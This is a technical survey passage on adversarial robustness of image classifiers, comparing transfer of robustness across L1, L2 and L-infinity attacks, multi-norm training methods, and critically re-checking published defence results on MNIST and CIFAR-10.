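L-infinity training gave nearly as much L2 robustness as L2 training did, far beyond the guaranteed radius of 0.03. That would make sense if the network relies on many pixels, as in the linear example. L2 training gave only about half as much L-infinity robustness as L-infinity training did. Neither L-infinity training nor clean accuracy is a good guide to L1 robustness, where the attacker can concentrate the whole budget on a dozen values.

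The poor result for L1 training probably comes from a weak attack during training. In the L1 norm, the steepest step changes only one pixel value at a time, which makes plain PGD very slow. Tramèr and Boneh instead change all the values with the largest gradient entries at once. Their L1-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 66.2% accuracy at a smaller L1 budget of 7.8, and 53.4% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

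In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran a larger comparison on 100 classes of ImageNet. They trained ResNet-50 networks against five types of attack at a range of sizes, then tested each network against 32 combinations of type and size. Networks trained against L2 attacks were slightly less accurate under L-infinity attacks than networks trained against L-infinity attacks, but more accurate under all the other types.

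That is a much better result for L2 training than the one in Maini and colleagues' table, and the budgets probably explain part of the difference. Kang and colleagues compared L-infinity budgets of 1 to 16, on a scale from 0 to 255, with L2 budgets of 300 to 4,800. With 150,528 values per image, each L2 budget extends 77% of the way to the corners of the matching L-infinity ball. On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 0.5 extends only 30% of the way to the corners of an L-infinity ball with a budget of 0.03. Whether robustness transfers therefore depends heavily on the budgets compared, and Kang and colleagues recommend testing a range of them. They suggest that training with the smallest budget should barely lower clean accuracy, and that the largest should either defeat adversarial training or confuse a person.

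### Why one model may not manage both norms

Partial transfer raises the question of whether better training could give full robustness in every norm at once. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data it cannot. Their example has one strong feature and many weak ones. With numbers filled in, it works like this:

1. The label y is +1 or −1. The strong feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest.
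2. Each of 10,000 weak features is normally distributed around 0.03 · y with a standard deviation of 1. One of them is almost useless, but the sign of their sum is right 99.9% of the time.
3. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature's average from 0.03 to −0.03, so that together they indicate the wrong label. The strong feature hardly moves.
4. An attacker who can change one feature by 2 can reverse the strong feature and leave the weak ones alone.

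An input of class +1 after the L-infinity attack has exactly the same distribution as an input of class −1 after the attack on the strong feature. In both, the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. Any answer that is right for one is therefore wrong for the other, so the model's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%.

Tramèr and Boneh state this for L1 and L-infinity, but the argument also applies to an L2 budget of 2, because a change to a single feature has the same size in every norm. A separate model for each attack would do much better. A model that uses only the strong feature keeps 95% accuracy under the L-infinity attack, and one that adds up the weak features keeps 84% under any L2 attack with a budget of 2.

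Photographs are not built this way, and Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such simple distributions need not show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Their experiments do show a trade-off on real images, though. On MNIST, they trained networks on one norm at a time and on all three, either averaging the losses or using only the highest:

| Training | Clean | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 2 | L1, 10 | All three |
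|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Average loss | 97.3% | 76.7% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Worst loss | 97.2% | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% |

Without a trade-off, a single network could match the best accuracy in each column and resist attacks in all three norms on up to 71.8% of the images. The best network reached 52.4%. Part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking, because the networks trained on all three norms had again learned thresholds that blocked the L1 and L2 attacks used in training.

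The drop in accuracy was smaller on CIFAR-10, where Tramèr and Boneh used an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 7.8. Worst-loss training gave 61.1% accuracy over both norms, about five points below the 66.2% that would be possible without a trade-off. Clean accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92.0% for L-infinity training alone.

Tramèr and Boneh point out that a test-time ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of change, may be robust to neither. If the ensemble sums their logits, for instance, one confidently wrong classifier can outweigh the other.

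### Training on several norms

The average-loss and worst-loss methods extend the min-max objective in the most direct way. With a budget εₚ for each norm p, the inner part becomes

average loss: Σₚ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ εₚ of J(x + δ, y)

worst loss: maxₚ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ εₚ of J(x + δ, y)

Lin and colleagues' loop is closer to the average-loss method because it adds the images from every attack to the training set. However, it uses stored images instead of fresh ones. The worst-loss method matches the attacker's aim more closely. Both methods need a full attack in every norm, so three norms take about three times as much computation as one.

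Maini and colleagues argue that separate attacks miss something, because each one searches only its own ball. Their method, multi steepest descent, builds one change using all the norms:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Take a separate trial step for each norm. The L-infinity and L2 steps are the usual PGD ones, and the L1 step follows only the largest gradient entries.
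3. Return each trial image to the ball for its norm.
4. Keep the trial image with the highest loss, and repeat from there.

All the trial steps share one gradient, so the method takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary adversarial training. Maini and colleagues compared it with their own versions of the simpler methods, at the budgets in the tables above:

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, all attacks | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, all attacks |
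|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 99.1% | 3.7% | 83.3% | 15.6% |
| Average loss | 99.1% | 34.9% | 84.6% | 40.6% |
| Worst loss | 98.6% | 42.1% | 81.0% | 34.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 98.3% | 58.4% | 81.1% | 47.0% |

Worst-loss training did better than average-loss training on MNIST and worse on CIFAR-10, so neither is a safe default. Both were hard to tune. On MNIST, only a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried for worst-loss training gave more than 40% accuracy, while about 40% of the runs with multi steepest descent exceeded 50%. Nearly all the networks scored above 50% when tested only with gradient-based attacks, and a gradient-free attack caused most of the drop in accuracy. A defender who chose among these settings using PGD alone would have had little chance of picking a good one.

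### Training only on the extreme norms

Training on L2 may be unnecessary if the model is already robust in L1 and L-infinity. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models*, base a cheaper method on this idea. For a linear score, a short calculation explains it. The L1 distance to an error is s divided by the largest weight, and the L-infinity distance is s divided by the sum of the weights' sizes. The squared L2 norm of the weights is never more than the largest weight times that sum, so

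L2 distance ≥ √( L1 distance × L-infinity distance )

With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 and 8/255, this gives √(12 × 8/255), or 0.61, which covers the common L2 budget of 0.5. The two balls alone would guarantee only 0.22, the radius of the largest L2 ball that fits inside their union. The larger value relies on the boundary being flat, because a flat boundary that keeps both balls on the correct side must also keep every point between them there. Deep networks have curved boundaries, so Croce and Hein only conjecture that the result holds for them, and test it by experiment.

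Their method, extreme-norm adversarial training, runs an attack in only one norm for each batch and alternates between L1 and L-infinity, adapting the choice as training goes on. They applied it and the older methods for three epochs to a CIFAR-10 network that already had L-infinity robustness. The figures are averages over five runs, except those for the starting network:

| Method | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | All three | Seconds per epoch |
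|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| Random norm for each batch | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| Average loss | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| Worst loss | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| Multi steepest descent | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| Extreme norms | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

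Extreme-norm training raised L2 accuracy from 59.8% to 68.1% without using any L2 attacks, which is good evidence for the geometric argument. It matched the accuracy of worst-loss training over all three norms in about a third of the time, but clean accuracy fell by one point and L-infinity robustness by nearly four. Croce and Hein also fine-tuned a much larger CIFAR-10 network and reached more than 51% accuracy over all three norms. On ImageNet, a single epoch was enough to make a robust model resistant in several norms.

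The table supports multi steepest descent less strongly than Maini and colleagues' results do. Its lead over worst-loss training on CIFAR-10 is 12 points in their comparison but 0.4 points here, a gap within the variation between runs. One likely reason is that Croce and Hein started from a network that was already robust, so the simpler methods were less likely to fail. If so, the main benefit of multi steepest descent is more reliable training from scratch.

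### Newer approaches

Later work has continued to look for a better compromise. *RAMP* (2024) also aims at robustness to several norms at once. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train a separate copy of the network for each task and combine the weights instead of the losses. One copy trains against L-infinity attacks and another against L2 attacks, and a third can train on clean images. With θ₁ and θ₂ for the weights of two copies, the combined network follows a slow average:

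θ ← 0.999 · θ + 0.001 · ( γ · θ₁ + (1 − γ) · θ₂ )

The value of γ sets the balance between the two tasks. After an initial period, the procedure regularly resets each copy to the combined weights so that the copies stay close enough to average. Only the combined network runs at test time, so the method adds no computation per prediction, unlike a voting ensemble. Training still needs separate weight updates for each copy.

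Wang, Mo and colleagues report better trade-offs than earlier methods, both between clean and robust accuracy and between L-infinity and L2 robustness. They train the variants on L-infinity and L2 but not on L1, the norm on which the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks do worst in the tables above.

An average over norms can hide a poor worst case, just as an average over attacks can. Croce and Hein's starting network averaged 38.5% accuracy over the three norms but classified only 7.7% of the images correctly under all three. A column headed "union" should contain the worst-case figure, but it is worth checking how the paper calculated it.

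Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and uses attention to weigh them against each other. Their attacker may change every patch by up to τ, in any Lₚ norm with p of at least 2. If the patch that carries the class signal has an L2 length of ‖μ‖₂, their limit on the test error under L2 attacks is

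exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖₂)² )

where C is a constant, d is the number of values per patch and SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. The limit weakens as τ approaches the length of the signal. At moderate budgets, attention stops learning and the network behaves like a linear model.

This theory uses the same norm and budget in training and testing, so it describes how robust a transformer can become to the attack it trained on but does not predict whether that robustness transfers to other attacks. Its results are also harder to compare with other work because the budget applies to each patch. If an attacker changes each of 16 patches by an L2 length of τ, the whole image changes by an L2 length of 4τ.

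### Changes outside every norm ball

An attacker may also rotate an image, shift it or bend it slightly. A person would hardly notice a shift of one pixel, but it can change many pixel values by large amounts and so fall far outside the usual budgets.

Two of Kang and colleagues' five attack types were of this kind. One limits changes to the JPEG coefficients, and the other moves pixels along a smooth field, as if the picture were printed on rubber. Robustness to the second attack carried over poorly. Training against its larger sizes generally improved accuracy against those sizes but lowered it against every other type of attack.

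Tramèr and Boneh tested rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks withstood both L-infinity attacks and these rotations and shifts on only 8.7% of the images. Training on whichever of the two attack types produced the higher loss raised this to 65.7%. But when the attacker combined the two, using part of the budget for a rotation and the rest for pixel changes, accuracy fell to 56.0%. On MNIST, the same combination lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

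Mixing two norms helps the attacker much less. Suppose a full L-infinity attack lowers a linear score by a, and a full L1 attack lowers it by b. An attack that uses a share β of the L-infinity budget and 1 − β of the L1 budget lowers the score by β · a + (1 − β) · b, which is never more than the larger of a and b. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network behaved much like this, with mixing lowering its accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

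### Choosing norms for training and testing

A defender should train on every norm for which the model must be robust, unless there is a specific reason to expect transfer. The best-supported exception is L2, when training covers both L1 and L-infinity. The square-root rule gives a starting point for choosing the budgets. On MNIST, an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and an L1 budget of 10 cover an L2 distance of about 1.7. Covering an L2 distance of 2 with the same L-infinity budget would require an L1 budget of about 13.

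In Lin and colleagues' loop, this would mean making the training images with L-infinity PGD and an efficient L1 attack, and keeping DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner for the test, so that both the attacks and the norm are new to the model. If the defender trains on all four attacks, good results against them show that the training worked, but not that it generalises to another norm.

A held-out L2 test also needs a gradient-free attack, since DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner can fail on a network with learned thresholds. The Boundary Attack is a reasonable choice because it exposed this failure on MNIST. A sparse attack, in L0 or L1, is worth adding even if the defender does not claim robustness to it. Scionis and colleagues note that models with good L2 and L-infinity robustness can be much weaker against sparse changes, which the available benchmarks do not cover.

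It also makes sense to hold out one type of change outside the norm balls, such as small rotations, and to report the result separately. Held-out tests have to stay out of every decision about training. If a poor L2 result leads the defender to change the noise level or retrain again, L2 is no longer held out, and testing transfer again requires another norm.

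## Checking the published results

Lin, Njilla and Xiong tested their defence with white-box attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The figures below come from *Secure machine learning against adversarial samples at test time*, except for the last two columns, which are calculated from them. "Survive all four" gives the limits on the share of images that the model classifies correctly under all four attacks.

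| Dataset and model | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | BIM | DeepFool | Average | Survive all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original model | 29% | 7% | 7% | 29% | 18% | 0% to 7% |
| MNIST, ordinary adversarial training | 98% | 49% | 98% | 42% | 72% | 0% to 42% |
| MNIST, full defence | 100% | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 96% to 98% |
| CIFAR-10, original model | 16% | 46% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 0% to 8% |
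| CIFAR-10, full defence | 47% | 78% | 80% | 36% | 60% | 0% to 36% |

On MNIST, the full defence's accuracies under the four attacks add up to 396%, so it classifies at least 396 − 300 = 96% of the images correctly under all four. On CIFAR-10 they add up to 241%, which is less than 300%, so the lower limit is zero. Allowing for errors on clean images raises that limit to at most 241 − 3 × 80 = 1%, because the model keeps 80% accuracy under BIM and its clean accuracy should be at least that high.

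An attacker who runs only DeepFool defeats the CIFAR-10 model on 64% of the images, so the 60% average is of little use to a defender. These limits assume that all four attacks used the same test images, and they describe four particular runs. Since DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner usually work in L2 and the other two in L-infinity, the remaining 36% is not a robust accuracy at any single perturbation budget.

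Sampling error cannot explain the difference between the two datasets. Even with only 100 test images, as in Lin and colleagues' noise experiment, the 95% Wilson interval around 36% would run from 27% to 46%. The near-perfect MNIST result did not carry over to colour photographs, where the defence helped but left most images open to at least one of the four attacks.

### What the 99% measures

The abstract gives an accuracy of "99% on average on the standard test set". A standard test set normally means unaltered images, which suggests that the figure is clean accuracy. However, the four MNIST accuracies under attack also average exactly 99%, and "on average" fits four attacks better than one set of clean images.

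Under either reading, the 99% figure is almost certainly for MNIST, the easier dataset, and so doesn't measure the method's robustness in general. The CIFAR-10 accuracies under attack average 60%, and a clean accuracy of 99% would be exceptionally high for a robust CIFAR-10 model. The models ranked second to fifth on the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026 classify between 93.1% and 93.6% of clean images correctly.

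If 99% is the clean accuracy, the 100% under FGSM is slightly too high, since a sound attack should never raise accuracy. But a one-point difference is too small to support a conclusion. It could come from rounding, a small sample, or a test restricted to images the model had already classified correctly. Label leaking could also explain it, and would be a more serious problem.

The abstract also names PGD, but the white-box results are for BIM. The two attacks differ mainly in PGD's random start. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr et al.) reports that a random first step made FGSM significantly stronger, even against models without adversarial training. High accuracy under BIM therefore does not establish high accuracy under PGD.

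### FGSM does more damage than BIM

On the original CIFAR-10 model, BIM lowers accuracy more than FGSM, as it should. On the defended model, FGSM lowers accuracy to 47%, but BIM lowers it only to 80%. At least 33% of the images are therefore misclassified under FGSM, a one-step attack, but classified correctly under BIM, its iterated version. If both attacks have the same perturbation limit and BIM runs for enough steps, that share should be close to zero.

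Different budgets could be an innocent explanation for the reversal. Suppose FGSM may change each pixel value by 0.03 and BIM by only 0.02. If a third of the images have their nearest error between those two distances, only FGSM can break them. The original model need not show the same reversal, since nearly all its images may have an error within 0.02, and FGSM's single step may overshoot some of those errors. Strauss and colleagues used such a pair of budgets on CIFAR-10, and their undefended network scored 17.78% under FGSM and 11.92% under BIM, not far from the 16% and 8% here. Too few steps would have much the same effect as a smaller budget. Five steps of 0.002 can change a pixel value by at most 0.01, even if the stated limit is higher.

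Three other explanations would count against the defence:

- Retraining may have distorted the gradient near the clean image. BIM would then wander in small steps, while FGSM's one large step could still land on an error by luck.
- The test images may come from an earlier model. An iterated attack fits its changes closely to the model it attacks, so they can transfer to a retrained model less well than FGSM's cruder changes.
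- The "adversary" class may have absorbed the attack. BIM would raise the probability of "adversary" more thoroughly than FGSM, and if such answers count as successes for the defence, a stronger attack can produce a higher score.

An evaluator can separate these cases with little extra work. The first step is to run both attacks on the finished model at the same budget, with enough BIM steps to cross the permitted region several times, and list the images on which only FGSM succeeds. If there are almost none, the attack settings caused the published reversal. If there are still many, a random start and attack images from a separately trained network will help show whether the gradient is the problem. To check the role of the extra class, the evaluator can aim the attack at each wrong class in turn and count the "adversary" predictions separately.

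### Carlini-Wagner does less damage than DeepFool

A second reversal appears even without the defence. The original CIFAR-10 model has 46% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner and 13% under DeepFool, so at least 33% of the images are misclassified under DeepFool but not under Carlini-Wagner. Yet in Carlini and Wagner's tests on CIFAR-10, their attack needed much smaller L2 changes than DeepFool, 0.17 on average against 0.85. With the same L2 cut-off for both, Carlini-Wagner should reduce accuracy at least as much as DeepFool.

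Retraining cannot have caused this result, because the original model had not been retrained. The model's gradient is probably not useless either, since the other three attacks use it successfully. The cause must be in how the evaluation ran or scored the attacks, and three settings could produce this result.

One possible explanation is a stricter cut-off for Carlini-Wagner. A limit near the median distance to an error would leave about half the images correctly classified on any model. This would be harmless if the evaluator stated it, but the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool columns would not be comparable.

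The search for the constant c may also have been too short. Lin and colleagues timed the attacks and found that Carlini-Wagner could make adversarial images faster than BIM on a graphics processor. Carlini-Wagner at its usual settings needs many times more gradient passes than BIM, so if they compared total time, either the BIM software used the processor inefficiently or the Carlini-Wagner run was short.

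The third possible explanation is rounding, which fits the pattern of results well. An L2 change of 0.17, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by 0.17/√3072 ≈ 0.003, or about 0.8 of a step on the 0–255 scale. Saving the image in an ordinary format could erase much of that. A typical DeepFool change on CIFAR-10 is larger, at about four steps per value. On MNIST, a Carlini-Wagner change of 1.36 is about 12 steps per value, so rounding would matter much less, and the attack did reduce the original model to only 7% accuracy.

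None of this proves that the attack was weak. But until someone rules these explanations out, the defended model's 78% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner is poor evidence of robustness, because the undefended model still classified almost half the images correctly under the same attack. Carlini-Wagner and BIM, which Lin and colleagues count among the most effective attacks, did the least damage to their CIFAR-10 model.

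The DeepFool results also need a cut-off on perturbation size. Without one, the 99% accuracy on MNIST must come from an unfinished run or from images made on another model. Even with a cut-off, testing with DeepFool alone can greatly overstate L2 robustness, as it did for the adversarially trained MNIST network that Schott and colleagues tested.

### What the defence gained

The gain over ordinary adversarial training on MNIST is still the best evidence for the method. Accuracy rises from 49% to 98% under Carlini-Wagner, from 42% to 99% under DeepFool, and slightly under the other two attacks. If the settings were the same for both models, the extra components of the defence had an effect beyond that of ordinary adversarial training.

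Ordinary adversarial training already scored 98% under FGSM and BIM, so nearly all the gain is in the two minimum-norm attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. The retraining loop draws its training images from several attacks, including these two, which gives the model an advantage when it is tested against them. The gain may therefore not extend to unfamiliar attacks.

The comparison also changes the noise, the soft labels, the range of attacks, the repeated rounds and the test-time check all at once, and any one of them could account for most of the gain. On CIFAR-10, the baseline is an undefended model, so the comparison can't show whether the rise from 8% to 80% under BIM came from these additions or from adversarial training itself.

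Lin and colleagues also want the system to recognise doubtful inputs, which accuracy alone does not measure well. A system that passes suspicious images to a person can be useful even if it cannot identify what they show. The meaning of the published figures therefore depends on how "adversary" answers are scored. If they count as errors, the system may have safely flagged some of the 64% of CIFAR-10 images it got wrong under DeepFool. If they count as successes, the 36% it got right includes images it flagged but never identified, so the share it correctly identified is below 36%.

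The defence also makes attacks harder for someone who does not know about it. In these tests, a stock Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the original MNIST model on 93 images out of 100 and the defended one on two. Even an attacker who could try all four attacks would succeed on at most four images in 100. Many real attackers will have less access than these white-box tests assume, and a system that stops unmodified attack software has some practical value. The protection is much weaker on CIFAR-10, where a stock DeepFool attack still works on almost two images in three.

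Lin and colleagues say they did not study adaptive attacks. Their results therefore don't show whether the defence holds when an attacker requires an input to get the same wrong label with and without noise, or avoids the "adversary" class by targeting a particular wrong digit. Adaptive attackers could defeat all three of the combined defences that He and colleagues studied, so having several parts is no reason to expect this defence to do better.

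### An ensemble with 89% on CIFAR-10

Mani, Moh and Moh (2019) make a stronger claim for a similar method in *Towards Robust Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples Attack*. Their defence retrains several models on adversarial images and combines them by soft voting (averaging the models' probabilities). They do not mention Gaussian noise when describing the method, so their work is relevant to retraining and ensembles but not to the full combination with noise.

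The published tests used ResNet34, a 34-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with six attacks: FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, the L2 and L-infinity versions of Carlini-Wagner, and the iterative least-likely class method, which works like BIM but aims at the class the model considers least probable. Accuracy was at least 89.31% under every attack and reached 96.24% under DeepFool. *On Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Mani, 2019) describes ordinary adversarial retraining as effective against some attacks but not against more sophisticated ones, and this weakness was the starting point for the work.

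Worst-case accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all six attacks, can be at most 89.31%. If accuracy was 89.31% under five attacks and 96.24% under DeepFool, the six accuracies add up to 542.79%, which guarantees only that at least 42.79% of the images are classified correctly under all six. That lower bound is still high for CIFAR-10, provided that every attack targeted the finished ensemble.

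The DeepFool result makes that doubtful. Soft voting averages the members' probabilities, and this average has an ordinary gradient, so DeepFool can attack the ensemble as if it were a single network. A score of 96.24% is therefore possible only if the size of the change to each image was tightly limited, the search failed, or the adversarial images were made on another model.

The results as a whole would fit best if the attack images were generated on another model. DeepFool stops just past the boundary of the network it attacks, and a second network rarely has its boundary in exactly the same place, so it classifies many of those images correctly even without a defence. Zantedeschi and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network, for example, classified 77.79% of transferred Carlini-Wagner images correctly. Retraining on such images should raise accuracy further, and averaging several retrained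 models should add a little more. Accuracy would then be close to that on clean images, and DeepFool would be among the easiest attacks to withstand.

If that is what happened, 89.31% is a valid measurement, but only of resistance to adversarial images generated on a different model from the defender's. That resistance can matter when the attacker has no access to the system, but the figure doesn't show how the ensemble fares against an attacker who has all its weights.

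A simple and decisive re-test would be to run PGD with a budget of 8/255 on the loss of the averaged probabilities, using several random starts and at least 100 steps. An attack of this kind broke EMPIR, the three-network ensemble. When Devvrit and colleagues attacked their own voting ensembles with a method designed for voting, the best set of three adversarially trained networks kept 59.84% accuracy, almost 30 points below Mani and colleagues' lowest figure.

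### Against the RobustBench leaders

Mani and colleagues' lowest accuracy would put a 2019 ensemble of ResNet34 networks far above the leaders of the RobustBench ranking for L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, where the usual budget is 8/255. These are the models in second to fifth place in April 2026:

| Rank | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
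| 2 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

The third-placed model used 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the two below it used 50 million each. MixedNUTS, which combines several networks, ranks sixth. It keeps 69.71% accuracy under attack, slightly less than the single networks above it.

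The second-placed entry is also a recent example of a model that did worse against an adaptive attack than against the standard set, AutoAttack. Its accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under versions of APGD that used BPDA. The difference is only about two points because the model was robust to begin with, but AutoAttack had still overstated its robustness.

Mani and colleagues' 89.31% is not directly comparable with RobustBench's 73.10%. The RobustBench figure is a worst case over several attacks, all using one norm and one budget and targeting the listed model. Mani and colleagues' figure is the lowest of six separate accuracies, and their attacks cover more than one norm. If their adversarial images came from another network, the attacker's knowledge also differs between the two tests. An ensemble that kept 89.31% under RobustBench's conditions would have been about 16 points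 ahead of the second-placed model, five years earlier and with much smaller networks.

Lin and colleagues' 36% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about half that of the second-placed model, but the same caution applies to this comparison. The 36% was measured under DeepFool, which could be a harder test than 8/255 in L-infinity if the L2 cut-off was generous. Their 80% under BIM would exceed every accuracy under attack in the table above if the budget were 8/255, which is a further reason to suspect a smaller budget or a weak attack. A proper comparison would require running AutoAttack on the retrained models at 8/255, then adding an attack that accounts for the noise and the voting.

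### A recent relative

Similar claims still appear in print. Pham, Ho and Doan (2025), in *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*, train convolutional networks on adversarial images together with a penalty that keeps the weights or the gradients small. Their version with several attacks first trains on clean images and then fine-tunes the network on

L = L(clean) + γ₁ · L(FGSM) + γ₂ · L(PGD) + γ₃ · L(BIM) + γ₄ · L(C&W) + γ₅ · L(penalty)

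where each γ sets the weight of one term. The method makes its adversarial images during training instead of storing them for a whole round, which avoids one weakness of Lin and colleagues' loop. It uses no Gaussian noise, and its "ensemble" is a set of attacks rather than a set of models that vote.

Pham and colleagues report that PGD originally lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 65.93% and that training with this loss reduced the drop to 0%. The version with a single attack and a weight penalty also reduced the drop to 0%, and on MNIST it cut the drop under Carlini-Wagner from 100% to 0.31%. They also report that the version with several attacks keeps classification accuracy within 10% of the original.

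An accuracy drop of exactly zero under attack should worry an evaluator more than a drop of 20 points. The second-placed RobustBench model loses 20.5 points between clean images and the best known attack. Any classifier that makes mistakes on photographs is likely to have some correctly classified images close to a decision boundary, and a working attack with a meaningful budget should push at least a few of them across. If an attack pushes none across, the budget is very small, the gradient is misleading, or the adversarial images were generated for another model. The undefended network's large drop makes a very small budget less likely.

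The paper tests with FGSM, PGD, BIM and Carlini-Wagner, which all appear in the training loss above, so the test of that version includes no unfamiliar attack. Because the defence adds no noise, vote or rejection rule at test time, a careful white-box attack on the finished network would be a sufficient adaptive attack. It would need several losses and random starts, plus a gradient-free method such as Square Attack, since a penalty on gradients can make them less informative without moving adversarial examples any further from the original inputs.

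Two of the printed formulas also need checking against the code before anyone reuses them. BIM should return each pixel value to within ε of the original, but the formula clips it only to the range from 0 to 1. Twenty steps of 0.01 could then move a value by 0.2 even if the stated budget were 0.03. In the targeted Carlini-Wagner loss, the two logits are the wrong way round:

max( 0, Z(x′)ₜ − max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} )

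This term is already zero for a clean image of any other class, because the target's logit is not the highest. An attack that followed the formula would therefore minimize its loss by returning the image unchanged, and the model would appear perfectly robust. The untargeted formula has the logits in the right order, and an attack that reduced the undefended MNIST network's accuracy to zero cannot have contained this error. Still, anyone who copies the targeted version into a new evaluation would report clean accuracy as robustness.
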